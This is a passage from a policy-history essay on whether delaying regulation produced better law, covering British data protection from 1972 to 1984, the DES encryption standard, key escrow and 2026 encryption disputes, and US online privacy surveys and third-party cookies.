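The committee's advice depended on the standing body, because without it nobody had the job of learning while the government waited. The government never created it. In the Commons debate in Hansard's *Privacy (Younger Report)* (1973), the home secretary observed that the committee had not found a very serious or rapidly worsening situation. The minister hoped to publish a White Paper, a statement of government policy, later that year, but it did not appear until December 1975. In the meantime Parliament dealt with credit reference agencies, a specific problem for which the committee had proposed a definite remedy. As a minister reported in Hansard (1977), the Consumer Credit Act 1974 required these agencies to hold licences and gave people access to the files held on them.

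The small number of complaints, two hundred letters, could mean either that harm was rare or that it was hidden. People can complain only about records they know of, and the government acknowledged in its White Paper that few people might know what their computer records contained. McBride (1984), in *Citizen's Privacy and Data Banks*, later pointed out that someone who suffers an adverse decision may never learn that a record was the reason. A general right to see one's own records would have helped to show whether harm was rare or hidden. It would have been an evidence-seeking rule, one that requires disclosure, testing or incident reports without restricting the technology itself. But the government was putting off that right along with other rules.

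### The White Paper and the Lindop Committee

The government changed its view in the 1975 White Paper. It again reported no proof of actual abuse, but decided that computer users "can no longer remain the sole judges" of their own safeguards. It now based its argument on the ability of computers to hold large stores of records that people could search from a distance, transfer quickly and combine in new ways. It promised legislation and a permanent supervisory body, and appointed another committee to work out the details.

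Sir Norman Lindop, the director of Hatfield Polytechnic, chaired this committee from July 1976. It received 307 submissions, met 50 times and, unlike Younger's committee, also studied government computers. It reported in July 1978, but according to The National Archives' *Data Protection Committee*, a printing dispute delayed publication until December. Lloyd considered the report the most comprehensive survey of the subject. The report recommended an independent authority, registration of everyone who used computers to handle personal information, and about 50 legally binding codes of practice, each for a particular kind of user.

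The government responded with more consultation. The home secretary, Merlyn Rees, thought it wrong to impose "a rigid time limit" on so complex a subject, according to Hansard (1978). Most replies had arrived by July 1979, after the Conservatives had taken office. Hansard (1980) records that in March 1980 a minister still could not say when a decision would come. That July, a member of Parliament asked the social services secretary what the Lindop proposals would cost the department. The secretary replied that nobody could estimate the cost until the codes of practice existed, according to Hansard (1980). The codes would come only after legislation, so delaying legislation could not have produced an estimate.

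In March 1981 the government decided in principle to legislate. It took Younger's principles from 1972 as its starting point and, to save money, rejected the independent authority Lindop had proposed. Ministers first planned to have the Home Office supervise computer users, then accepted a single independent registrar after strong criticism. They introduced a bill in December 1982, lost it when Parliament dissolved for the 1983 election, and then introduced a new version. The Data Protection Act became law on 12 July 1984. McBride noted that most of its enforcement powers would not take effect until about two years after the start date, which the home secretary had yet to set.

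### The Council of Europe convention and the fear of lost trade

The home secretary, William Whitelaw, wanted to legislate without delay because Britain risked sanctions from other European countries (Hansard, 1983). He told the Commons in April 1983 that there were still few reported cases of misuse in Britain, so new evidence of harm cannot explain the timing of the Act.

The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental body concerned with human rights, had opened a convention on data protection for signature in January 1981. Members could not cite privacy to block the flow of personal data to one another, but they could still block it to countries outside. Lloyd describes several cases in which the Swedish authorities had already stopped British companies from processing data for Swedish clients. In 1980 a leading industrialist wrote to *The Times* that other countries were beginning to see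 Britain as a "pirate offshore data haven". Computer companies that might otherwise have resisted regulation began to demand it, in what both Lloyd and McBride call an "unholy alliance" with civil libertarians.

Ministers were open about this. The Lord Chancellor told the Lords that joining the convention was vital if Britain's infant information technology industry was not to be "strangled at birth" (Hansard, 1983). Lord Elwyn-Jones, replying for Labour, said the convention had "presented a pistol to the Government's head". He had an interest in blaming the Conservatives, because he had sat in the Labour cabinet that began the open-ended consultation. But Warren and Dearnley (2005) reach a similar conclusion in *Data protection legislation in the United Kingdom*, using unpublished letters and memoranda. They say that momentum faded under both parties between 1979 and 1982. In their account,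 foreign legislation and the need to protect Britain's place in the information trade eventually produced a grudging Act. McBride adds that the government tried to do only the minimum the convention required.

Trade pressure explains when Britain legislated and how little it did, but not everything about the Act. In 1975, more than five years before the convention opened, the government had already announced that it intended to legislate. The Act's principles also go back to the Younger Committee, as the Lord Chancellor acknowledged. A government speaker in Hansard's *Data Protection Bill* said that legislation would have been almost impossible without Lindop's analysis, which is hard to reconcile with how few of Lindop's main recommendations survived. Lloyd found that the Act was not radically different from Baker's 1969 bill.

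### Whether waiting produced better law

Measured against the five questions, the two countries' delays had different faults.

| Question | United States: extending rules to companies | Britain: regulating computer databanks |
|---|---|---|
| What knowledge was promised? | A full account of private practice, in about two years | Continuing reports on computer use, with no end date; later, a detailed plan for legislation |
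| Who had to produce it? | A temporary federal commission | A standing body that the government never created; later, the Lindop Committee |
| Did it arrive? | Yes, in 1977 | The plan did, in 1978; the continuing reports did not |
| Was the window still open? | Technically yes, but political support had failed by the end of 1980 | Yes |
| Did the government use it? | Very little for companies | It used Younger's principles but not Lindop's authority or codes |

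The American record gives some support to the argument that delay prevented bad law. If Congress had applied the Privacy Act to every company in 1974, it would have subjected them all to the faulty definition and to rules that did not fit private organisations. A general law might also have been hard to replace once thousands of companies had adapted to it.

But the commissioners discovered many of these faults by watching how the Act worked in federal agencies. Their experience supports starting with a limited rule and studying it, rather than having no rule. The commissioners wanted laws better fitted to each field and advised against a general law, but Congress passed neither kind for insurance and medical care.

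In Britain, delay did not improve the design of the law. Lloyd argued that many of the Act's concepts may have been obsolete or inappropriate by the time it passed, because near-universal registration was no real check on users in the age of the personal computer and would drain the registrar's resources. Nobody knew how many systems the registrar would have to deal with. McBride reports that the Home Office estimated 80,000 and others between 300,000 and 500,000. Younger's standing body could have been collecting this kind of information since 1972. After twelve years of waiting, the government still lacked it, and Whitelaw expected the register created by the Act to supply it.

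Westin had warned that adding rules late would be extremely expensive. Britain's experience does not show whether he was right. Whitelaw promised that registering would mean answering half a dozen questions and paying a small fee, after which the registrar would leave most users alone. Requirements this light are cheap to add at any time. Rebuilding large systems around stricter limits on sharing might have cost far more in 1984 than in 1974, but neither country tried it.

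## Technical tests: encryption policy, 1975 to 2026

The inquiries into databanks relied largely on what organisations chose to tell them. Encryption policy allows a more rigorous test, because anyone with enough skill and equipment can attack a published system and show the result. Four American and British disputes since 1975 have depended on such evidence. One concerned the strength of a standard for protecting data, and the other three concerned powers that governments wanted, either to vet research or to read encrypted messages.

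### Keys and key escrow

An encryption system scrambles a message with a key, a secret string of bits (ones and zeros). The message is easy to unscramble with the key, but someone without it may have to try every possible key, a method called brute force. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many.

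Under key escrow, someone other than the user keeps a copy of the user's encryption key, or the means to rebuild it, so that government agents can read messages when the law allows. Later proposals with the same aim used the term "key recovery".

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS), renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, asked for an encryption method that anyone could use to protect computer data. IBM supplied one, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, evaluated it. In March 1975 NBS published it as the proposed Data Encryption Standard (DES), with a 56-bit key.

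Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer at Stanford, thought the key was too short. In *Foreword to Cracking DES* (1998), he recalled an early estimate that a $650 million machine could find a key in a week. After working on the problem with his colleague Martin Hellman, he cut the estimate to $20 million and a day. Their design used a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, so it would try every key in 20 hours and find the right one in 10 hours on average.

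Hellman sent these figures to NBS in October 1975. He wrote that DES was probably safe from commercial attack but might be extremely vulnerable to an intelligence agency, according to *The Data Encryption Standard*, an account by NBS officials Smid and Branstad. Diffie and Hellman argued that adding eight bits to the key would put an attack beyond even an intelligence agency's budget.

The National Bureau of Standards held a workshop on the question in August 1976. Its *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976) concluded that a machine able to find a key in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not operate before 1990. The participants estimated that their version of the million-chip machine would cost $72 million, and they gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. But Henry McDonald of Bell Telephone Laboratories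 described a much cheaper machine. At a cost of $1 million to $4 million, it would take about nine years to try every key with 1976 technology, but a similar machine would need only about a month by the mid-1980s if technology kept improving at the same rate.

Users and manufacturers agreed that the key could have been longer at little extra cost, but they thought 56 bits would meet their needs for 10 to 15 years. Some at the workshop warned that a longer key might delay the chips by a year or two, and others feared it would make the equipment impossible to export. NBS issued the standard unchanged in January 1977 and committed to reviewing it every five years.

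The government had therefore put off a stronger standard on the understanding that it would keep learning. It had also, in effect, been told when the existing standard would expire, which was between 1987 and 1992 in the users' judgment and around 1990 by the workshop's estimate.

### The public break

Outside researchers kept refining the estimates. Robert Jueneman of Satellite Business Systems published a forecast in 1981, and Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research produced a detailed design in 1993. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, built a machine in 1998.

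| Source | Cost of the machine | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1975 to 1976 | $20 million | 10 hours on average |
| NBS workshop, 1976, for a machine ready in 1990 | $72 million | 20 hours at most |
| Jueneman, 1981, for a machine in 1985 | $500,000 | 1 hour |
| Wiener, 1993 | About $1 million | 3.5 hours on average |
| EFF, 1998, the only machine built | Under $250,000 | Under 5 days on average |

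The first public break of DES came in 1997, when volunteers won a contest by finding a key in 96 days with thousands of computers pooled over the internet. In July 1998 EFF's machine won a later round in 56 hours. According to EFF, it had 1,536 custom chips and tried more than 88 billion keys a second. Trying every key at that speed would take nine and a half days, so finding the right one after about a quarter of them was somewhat lucky.

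EFF built the machine partly because paper designs had failed to persuade people. In *Overview*, the first chapter of its book about the project, EFF complained that five years after Wiener had published a design, companies still installed DES and members of Congress still accepted officials' assurances about its strength. EFF also quoted William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, who told a House committee in June 1997 that the effort that broke a 56-bit key in 96 days would have needed 7,000 years to break a 64-bit key. Eight extra bits multiply the work by 256, so the correct figure is about 67 years.

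### Why scheduled reviews did not act sooner

The government reaffirmed DES in 1983, 1988 and 1993. It asked for public comments each time, and most came from organisations that already used DES. Smid and Branstad report that 31 of the 33 comments in the second review supported another five years. Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, explained that organisations with a large installed base tended to favour reaffirmation unless someone could clearly identify a major weakness. Choosing a longer key in 1977 might have meant a delay of a year or two, but a decade later DES was locked in, because banks were using it to protect cash-machine PINs and enormous daily transfers.

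The choices NBS offered made reaffirmation even more likely. In 1987 it asked whether to keep the standard, withdraw it or restrict its uses, and said it would not consider technical changes to the algorithm during the review. This ruled out a longer key, which critics had wanted since 1975. Many respondents said that withdrawal would leave them unprotected because no adequate alternative existed.

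NBS had also never set a trigger, such as a cost of finding a key at which DES would no longer be acceptable, so each new estimate only added to an old argument. Officials had some reason to be sceptical of the estimates. Jueneman's machine for 1985 was cheaper and faster than the one Wiener designed eight years later. Diffie and Hellman had said in 1976 that the cost of each key might fall from $5,000 to $50 within ten years. Wiener's 1993 design would have cost about $80 a key if used continuously for five years, so they were right that the cost would fall but at least seven years too early.

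In 1984 the NSA began a programme to replace DES with secret algorithms of its own design, sealed inside chips. It was the agency best placed to know how weak DES was, but it also had an interest in reading other people's messages, and it did not publish what it knew.

Smid and Branstad reasonably defended the 1988 decision, arguing that most systems using DES had weaknesses far cheaper to exploit than the DES key, and that nobody should leave data unprotected while waiting for something better. The 1993 decision is harder to defend, because by then both official forecasts had expired and Wiener's design had appeared. In its notice of that decision, *Revision of FIPS 46-1 DES as FIPS 46-2*, NIST promised only to consider stronger alternatives at the next review in 1998.

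NIST did start on a replacement shortly before the first public break of DES, announcing plans for the Advanced Encryption Standard in January 1997. It completed the new standard at the end of 2001, after an open international competition. It told agencies in 1999 to move to Triple DES, which applies DES three times, and withdrew DES itself in 2005. The extent of the harm from these delays is unknown, since an intelligence agency that could read DES messages would have kept quiet about it. Part of the harm was irreversible because, as Diffie pointed out in 1998, anyone who had recorded DES messages over the previous two decades could now read them.

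### Voluntary review of research

While defending DES, the government also worried that cryptographers were learning too much. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from a home address, warned a professional society that papers at its upcoming symposium might break arms export law. The NSA denied any part in the letter. The following year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret, then withdrew the order after protests.

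The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said publicly in 1979 that open research was harming national security. The American Council on Education responded by forming the Public Cryptography Study Group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. Landau reports in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the agency preferred a voluntary arrangement but was also considering asking for a law.

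The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it approved a two-year trial of a voluntary system. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), authors could send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to submit a paper or accept the NSA's advice.

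Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge about actual systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be a first step towards a compulsory one. He also cited the Justice Department's view, set out in a memorandum, that using the export rules to stop private scientists from disclosing their ideas was unconstitutional. He wrote that the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of others.

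The trial produced some of the knowledge needed to decide whether to pass a law. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers by 1982 and Landau 35, but both reported that the NSA raised concerns about only two. According to Wallerstein, everyone involved was satisfied with both outcomes. The figures cover only authors who took part, so they could not rule out the NSA's main fear, a "blockbuster" paper that never reached its reviewers. But the field then produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so the reviewers probably saw a substantial share of them.

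Congress never followed the voluntary trial with a law giving the NSA power to review private cryptographic research before publication, and by the late 1990s researchers were presenting their work at annual conferences around the world. A law could have prevented little of what the NSA lost from waiting, because foreign researchers could have pursued the same questions anyway. Waiting also allowed a public community of experts to grow. NIST relied on that community to design and test the successor to DES, and an expert from that community found the flaw in the government's next proposal.

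### The Clipper chip and key recovery

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced a "voluntary program" to make telephone calls more private while meeting the needs of law enforcement (quoted in ACM 1994). Its centrepiece was the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant device containing a secret NSA algorithm called Skipjack. Skipjack's 80-bit key made it far stronger than DES, but the government would hold the means of recovering the key, so that agents with a court order could unscramble calls they had intercepted.

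Cryptographers objected that they could not examine the Skipjack algorithm because it was secret. The government let five outside experts study it, and they found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories discovered a flaw in the escrow system around the algorithm. Each chip attached a block of data to a call so that government agents could recover the key, and the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit code. A user could generate false blocks until one passed the check, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The two parties could then use the chip's strong encryption without the government being able to decrypt their call.

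The flaw Blaze found showed that a review confined to one component could miss a failure in the whole system. It threatened police access rather than users' privacy, so it did not prove that escrow would expose ordinary people to criminals. Smid, who worked on these standards at NIST, wondered whether a larger community of designers would have avoided the flaw.

Two expert studies then advised the government to hold back. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recommended that the government gain experience with escrow in its own operations before promoting it aggressively to everyone else, which applied the wait-and-learn approach to a government power. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), written by eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, was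 more hostile. It examined the costs and technical risks of any system that gives a government access to encrypted data.

An outsider can steal a stored key, and an insider can misuse it or be bribed to hand it over. Abelson and colleagues also warned that recovery requirements could make encryption so cumbersome or expensive that people would put off using it, just as computer networks were becoming more vulnerable. They thought the predictable risks and costs were very substantial at the scale the police wanted. In their 1998 edition, they placed the burden on supporters to show that the benefits were greater.

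The government regulated encryption without waiting for experience. It already limited exported products to an effective key length of 40 bits, short enough for a machine as fast as EFF's to try every key in under 13 seconds. In December 1996 it offered to let companies export DES if they agreed to add key recovery within two years. EFF reported that dozens of companies signed up but doubted that many would follow through.

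The policy failed within a few years. American companies feared that foreigners would not buy encryption products if Washington held the keys, and demand for escrowed products remained small. In January 2000 the Commerce Department began letting companies export most retail encryption products of any key length after a technical review. By 2001, Smid writes, the government had virtually abandoned key escrow.

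### Whether events bore the critics out

The critics were right about the market and right that the government's design was not ready, as Blaze showed in 1994. Their larger prediction, that a national system of stored keys would cause serious security failures, was never tested directly because nobody built one. The nearest evidence comes from other measures, such as the lasting vulnerabilities that Vermeer traced to export controls. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied some information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. A telephone company's surveillance system differs from a key escrow system, but both concentrate sensitive access in one place, and attackers have now shown that they will target such access.

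Law enforcement officials replied that brute force was too slow. FBI director Louis Freeh told Congress in 1997 that months of computing would be useless in a kidnapping. In 1998 Robert Litt of the Justice Department said that brute force could not protect the public in time, and that local police would never have the necessary machines. EFF accused officials of misleading Congress by basing their estimates on ordinary computers rather than specialised chips. That criticism was fair for DES, but the officials' main argument was still sound. Even EFF's machine took days over each key, and no conceivable machine can search the 128-bit keys that replaced DES. If only a product's user has the key, a court order to the manufacturer will not produce the message.

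It is less clear how much this hurt investigations. EFF cited a 1997 study by Dorothy Denning and William Baugh that found no case in which encrypted files had let a suspected criminal go free. Investigators usually got the text another way, such as by asking the suspect for the key or finding another copy. Denning was not hostile to the government's case, since she had been one of the five experts who vouched for Skipjack. But the study dates from a time when few people encrypted anything, so its findings can't be applied to a time when phones and messaging services encrypt automatically.

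In 2016, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock the phone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding an outside party that could unlock the phone. Each side of the encryption debate could cite the outcome. Investigators did have another way to unlock the phone, but only because that model had a weakness, and they could not count on finding one in the next model.

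Governments that waited could still legally order companies to provide access, but the growth of strong encryption made such orders more disruptive to carry out.

### Access to encrypted data in 2026

Britain has gone furthest in testing this. In January 2025 the government secretly ordered Apple to create a way into the encrypted data that users worldwide store in iCloud, according to reports collected in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai 2026). The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that leaves Apple without the keys to most of a user's stored data. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to turn it off to keep their accounts. Under the standard setting, Apple holds the keys to many kinds of data and can respond to legal demands for it.

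In July 2026, Apple filed a new complaint with the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. In November the tribunal required the government to confirm that the order existed. The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data* quotes the campaign group Liberty, one of the challengers, calling the ruling "a victory for transparency".

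The US Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the STOP CSAM Act, which targets child sexual abuse material. In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* (EFF, 4 December), Mullin (2026) argues that the act threatens the security of everyone who uses encrypted messaging. Congress may vote on the defence bill within days.

Britain gained access to more data because Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection, its stronger encryption setting. Britain did not show that Apple could keep that setting and also give the police a safe way in, so the case does not answer the objections of 1997. Supporters of access can fairly reply that the standard setting is also encrypted, that most organisations already let somebody else hold a spare key, and that public services are not usually expected to have perfect security. Smid agrees that key recovery proved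 useful to companies that wanted to recover their own files. But a company that chooses to keep its own spare keys takes on a much smaller risk than a government that requires access to the data of users around the world. Secrecy also makes the British approach harder to assess than DES or Clipper, because researchers cannot test a design that nobody is allowed to describe.

The security of existing encryption has meanwhile become less certain. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA said leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. Organisations may again have to replace encryption that many of their systems depend on, as they did with DES. If they had also built in access for governments, they would have to redesign and secure that too.

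## Surveys of company practice: privacy on the commercial internet since 1997

Outsiders could not examine what a company did with its customers' data the way they could test a cipher. In the late 1990s American officials tried to learn about companies' practices by surveying websites. They hoped that companies would protect privacy voluntarily, and warned that a law might follow if companies did not. By 2000 most of the officials in charge had concluded from the surveys that Congress should pass a law, but Congress never did.

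### The hands-off policy

In 1996 Congress added Section 230 to the Communications Act, protecting websites and internet providers from most legal liability for what their users post. Congress also declared a policy of preserving a "vibrant and competitive free market" for the internet, "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". It asked for no study and set no date for a review, and its preference for markets did not depend on anything it expected to learn.

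In March 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies and broadcasters, published *Digital Tornado*, a longer argument by one of its lawyers (Werbach 1997). The paper credited limited government intervention for much of the internet's rapid growth in the United States. It described the internet as a feedback loop in which more capacity makes new services possible, and these services create demand for more capacity. Rules written for telephone companies might break this loop. Werbach expected many of the difficult questions to "answer themselves" as companies adjusted their business models. He predicted that competition would remove the need for rules, not that governments would learn how to write them. The paper also excluded privacy from its scope.

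In July 1997 the Clinton White House issued *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Werbach, in *An Endless Spiral of Connectivity?*, recalls editing it, so the two documents are not independent opinions. The Framework's first principle was that the private sector should lead, and it warned that rules would probably be out of date before governments could enact them. On some subjects, though, it recommended waiting to learn more. It said electronic payment was changing too fast for good policy, so governments should monitor experiments case by case for the time being and might have to act later. On privacy, the White House supported industry self-regulation but promised to "reevaluate this policy" if that did not provide effective protection. It also said children's data needed prompt attention.

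The White House was less patient about tariffs. It wanted governments to agree quickly to keep internet trade free of them, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". It did not apply the same reasoning to the collection of personal data, although companies could come to depend on that too.

The promise to reconsider needed some definition of failure. In January 1998 the Commerce Department circulated a draft of NTIA's *Elements of Effective Self-Regulation for Protection of Privacy* (1998), which described what companies would have to do for self-regulation to be meaningful. A memo in the files of the White House's Domestic Policy Council described "a legislative solution" as a fallback if self-regulation proved inadequate.

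### Three years of surveys

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, surveyed how websites handled personal data. It judged the sites by four "fair information practices", which it traced to the 1973 federal report on computer databanks: notice of what data a site collects and how it uses them, choice over any further use, access for people to see and correct their data, and security against unauthorised use.

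The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) compares three surveys. The first, in 1998, covered over 1,400 sites in six samples, according to the FTC. Georgetown University professor Mary Culnan ran the second in 1999, and FTC staff carried out the third in February and March 2000.

| Survey | Main sample | Any privacy statement | All four practices, at least in part | Any privacy statement, busiest sites |
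|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 1998 | 674 commercial sites | 14% | – | 71% |
| Culnan, 1999 | Random sample of heavily visited sites | 66% | 10% | 93% |
| FTC, 2000 | 335 heavily visited sites | 88% | 20% | 100% |

The jump from 14 to 66 percent exaggerates the improvement because the 1998 sample represented all American commercial sites, while the later samples included only sites with heavy traffic. The figures for the busiest sites are easier to compare, and they also rose every year.

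The figures for all four practices were much lower, even though the FTC scored the 2000 survey generously. A site got credit for access if it let people correct a single item, such as an email address, and for security if it said anything about it. Even among the busiest sites, only 42 percent of those that collected identifying information got credit for all four. Access and security were the hardest practices to define, but leaving them out raised the results only to 41 percent of the random sample and 60 percent of the busiest sites.

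Industry enforced its privacy rules mainly through seals, which were badges for sites that agreed to follow certain practices and accept monitoring. Only 8 percent of the random sample displayed one, and little more than half of the sites with seals met the standard for all four practices.

Even with better scoring, the surveys would have recorded only what companies said about their use of data, and FTC staff had no way to check whether it was true. Some statements were also hard to interpret. One site said it did not sell or rent user information to anyone, then listed many circumstances in which it would give the information to business partners and sponsors.

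Counting notices also gave companies an easy way to improve their results. Commissioner Thomas Leary pointed out, in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), that more notices did not mean better-informed customers. The mere mention of privacy might lead people to think a site protected them well.

### The 2000 recommendation and the 2001 reversal

In 1998 the FTC advised Congress to hold off on a general privacy law. It warned that the government might need more authority unless industry developed "broad-based and effective" self-regulation. This came close to setting a condition for regulating, but the FTC did not say what share of websites would be enough. A year later, only a tenth of the sites in Culnan's sample addressed all four practices, and most commissioners again recommended giving industry more time.

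In May 2000 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to issue a report asking for a law that would require consumer websites to follow the four practices and leave the details to an agency. The majority wanted general wording that did not mention particular technologies, which partly answered the White House's worry that rules would become outdated. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, Swindle called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and saw no good reason to abandon self-regulation.

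Timothy Muris became chairman in June 2001, under President George W. Bush, and announced a new policy that October. Muris (2001), in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, said it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation", for several reasons:

- A 1999 banking law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, had produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices".
- An FTC advisory committee of 40 experts and interested parties had failed to agree on how much access people should have to their data.
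- Companies collected more information offline than online, so a law only for the internet made little sense.
- The growth of the internet was slowing, and the government needed much better data on the costs and benefits of a law.
- The FTC could do a great deal under existing law.

The banking notices were real evidence for waiting, because Congress had tried a law based on notices and it had worked badly. The point about offline records was reasonable, but it supported a broader law at least as well as it supported having no law, and the 1977 privacy commission had already examined many of those records. The request for data on costs and benefits was the weakest part of the argument, because Muris did not say who would collect the data, by when, or what result would justify a law.

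In the meantime, Muris planned for the FTC to spend 50 percent more on privacy, pursue companies that broke their promises and create a national list of people who did not want telemarketing calls. The list opened in 2003. He also had hopes for P3P, a technical standard that would let people set their privacy preferences once and screen out sites that did not meet them, but it never came into wide use.

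Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked* reports that privacy groups and some of the other commissioners welcomed the plan's extra enforcement, but said that refusing to recommend a law would penalise only the companies that had already adopted fair practices. They had a point, because the FTC could act against a company that broke its own privacy policy but, outside a few fields such as children's data, could not make a company adopt one. A careless company was therefore safest if it promised as little as possible.

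More surveys would probably not have settled the argument, because the two sides cited different figures from the same 2000 survey. Muris called industry's response impressive, noting that the share of sites with full privacy notices had risen from 2 to 62 percent in two years. The commissioners who asked for a law had emphasised that only 20 percent of sites addressed all four practices.

Foreign pressure had pushed Britain into legislating in 1984, but it had less effect on the United States. A European directive barred companies from sending personal data to countries without adequate protection. The White House responded in 1997 by asking Europe to interpret "adequate" flexibly. This led to Safe Harbor, an arrangement in which American companies promised to follow European privacy principles and the FTC could pursue those that broke the promise.

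### The children's privacy law

One survey, in 1998, led to a statute. It found that the vast majority of sites aimed at children collected personal information, and the FTC asked Congress for a law. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act four months later, as the FTC told a congressional committee in 1999. The act requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. In 2001 the FTC brought four cases under it, including two that ended in penalties of $35,000 each.

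Congress acted quickly on the survey's evidence about children's privacy partly because politicians already agreed on what to do about it. The White House had singled out the issue in 1997, and few people would argue that a ten-year-old could consent to marketing. The bill also affected only a small part of the industry. The same survey found that 92 percent of commercial sites in general collected personal information and only 14 percent disclosed anything about how they handled it, but the FTC did not ask for a general law that year.

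### Third-party cookies

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise the browser later. Shopping sites, for example, use cookies to remember what is in a customer's basket. A third-party cookie comes from another company with content on the page, usually an advertising network. Because the network places advertisements on many sites, it can recognise the same browser on all of them and build a record of what the user reads and buys.

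Engineers saw this danger early. In February 1997 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published a specification for cookies. Lou Montulli of Netscape, who had invented the cookie, co-wrote it. Under the specification, browsers were supposed to reject third-party cookies unless the user had chosen to allow them. The leading browsers, made by Netscape and Microsoft, accepted them by default anyway.

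The White House had predicted that year that technology would solve many privacy problems online, but the companies that could have adopted this technical solution declined to. The engineers had described the harm in advance, so nobody needed to wait to learn about it.

An industry grew up around the browser makers' choice. According to the FTC, spending on internet advertising rose from $267 million in 1996 to $4.6 billion in 1999. By early 2000, third parties were trying to place cookies at 57 percent of the sites in the FTC's random sample and 78 percent of the busiest sites. Most of these cookies came from advertising networks that built profiles of users. Among the sites with third-party cookies, only 22 percent in the random sample and 51 percent in the busiest group told visitors that third parties might place them.

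Apple's Safari blocked most third-party cookies from its launch in 2003, and Mozilla's Firefox began blocking those of known trackers by default in 2019. In January 2020 Google announced that Chrome, by then the most widely used browser, would phase out third-party cookies within two years. Publishers and advertisers depended on these cookies for revenue. Britain's competition authority feared that removing them would strengthen Google, because it learns so much from people's use of its own services that it needs the cookies less than its rivals do. Google postponed the change three times and dropped the plan in July 2024. In April 2025 it said it would not introduce a new prompt asking users to choose whether to allow third-party cookies.

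This was a limited kind of lock-in. The web still worked in Safari and Firefox without most third-party cookies, so a browser maker could change the default at any time. In 1997, when internet advertising was still a tiny business, two companies could have followed the specification with little effect on anyone else. By 2020, the same change threatened the income of many publishers and had become a matter for competition regulators.

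Advertisers might still have tracked users if browsers had followed the specification in 1997. They could have looked for other ways to recognise a browser, and had good reason to, because advertising paid for free services. But they would have had to persuade users to switch tracking on or find a way around the default that protected users.

### Federal privacy law in 2026

By September 2026 Congress had still not passed a general privacy law for companies and was continuing to legislate for one kind of record at a time, as it did after 1974. *Personal Privacy Protection* (Relyea, 2001) lists laws on drivers' records, health insurance and banking from the 1990s alone. *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), published by Captain Compliance, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, counted 49 federal privacy bills.

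The states have acted instead. A Republican bill, the SECURE Data Act, would replace 22 state laws with a single national standard, according to the news agency IANS in *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). Its supporters say this would make compliance simpler for small businesses, while critics say it would weaken stronger state laws such as California's. At a House hearing on 3 June, opponents called the bill weak and said it favoured companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that the bill's backers promoted it as an American alternative to Europe's regulations.

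Since 2001, the main disputes have shifted to state powers, the strength of the protections and international competition, and another survey of websites would not resolve them. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, defended the bill by saying, "We're competing with China to innovate."

Children's privacy legislation is again making more progress. In June, leading House members agreed to add privacy and data broker provisions to a children's internet safety bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill*, 2026). On 1 September, a House subcommittee put off a proposed social media ban for children and advanced a bill on parental consent (Roll Call, *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate*, 2026).

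### Whether restraint paid off

Defenders of the 1990s policy can point to the companies that grew under it. Amazon and eBay were small startups in 1997, and Google and Facebook did not yet exist as companies. "In many ways, we got it right," Werbach told a conference twenty years later, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Some of the alternatives at the time were also not sensible consumer protections. Werbach recalls telephone companies lobbying for per-minute charges on internet use, and Congress imposing broadcast-style indecency rules online.

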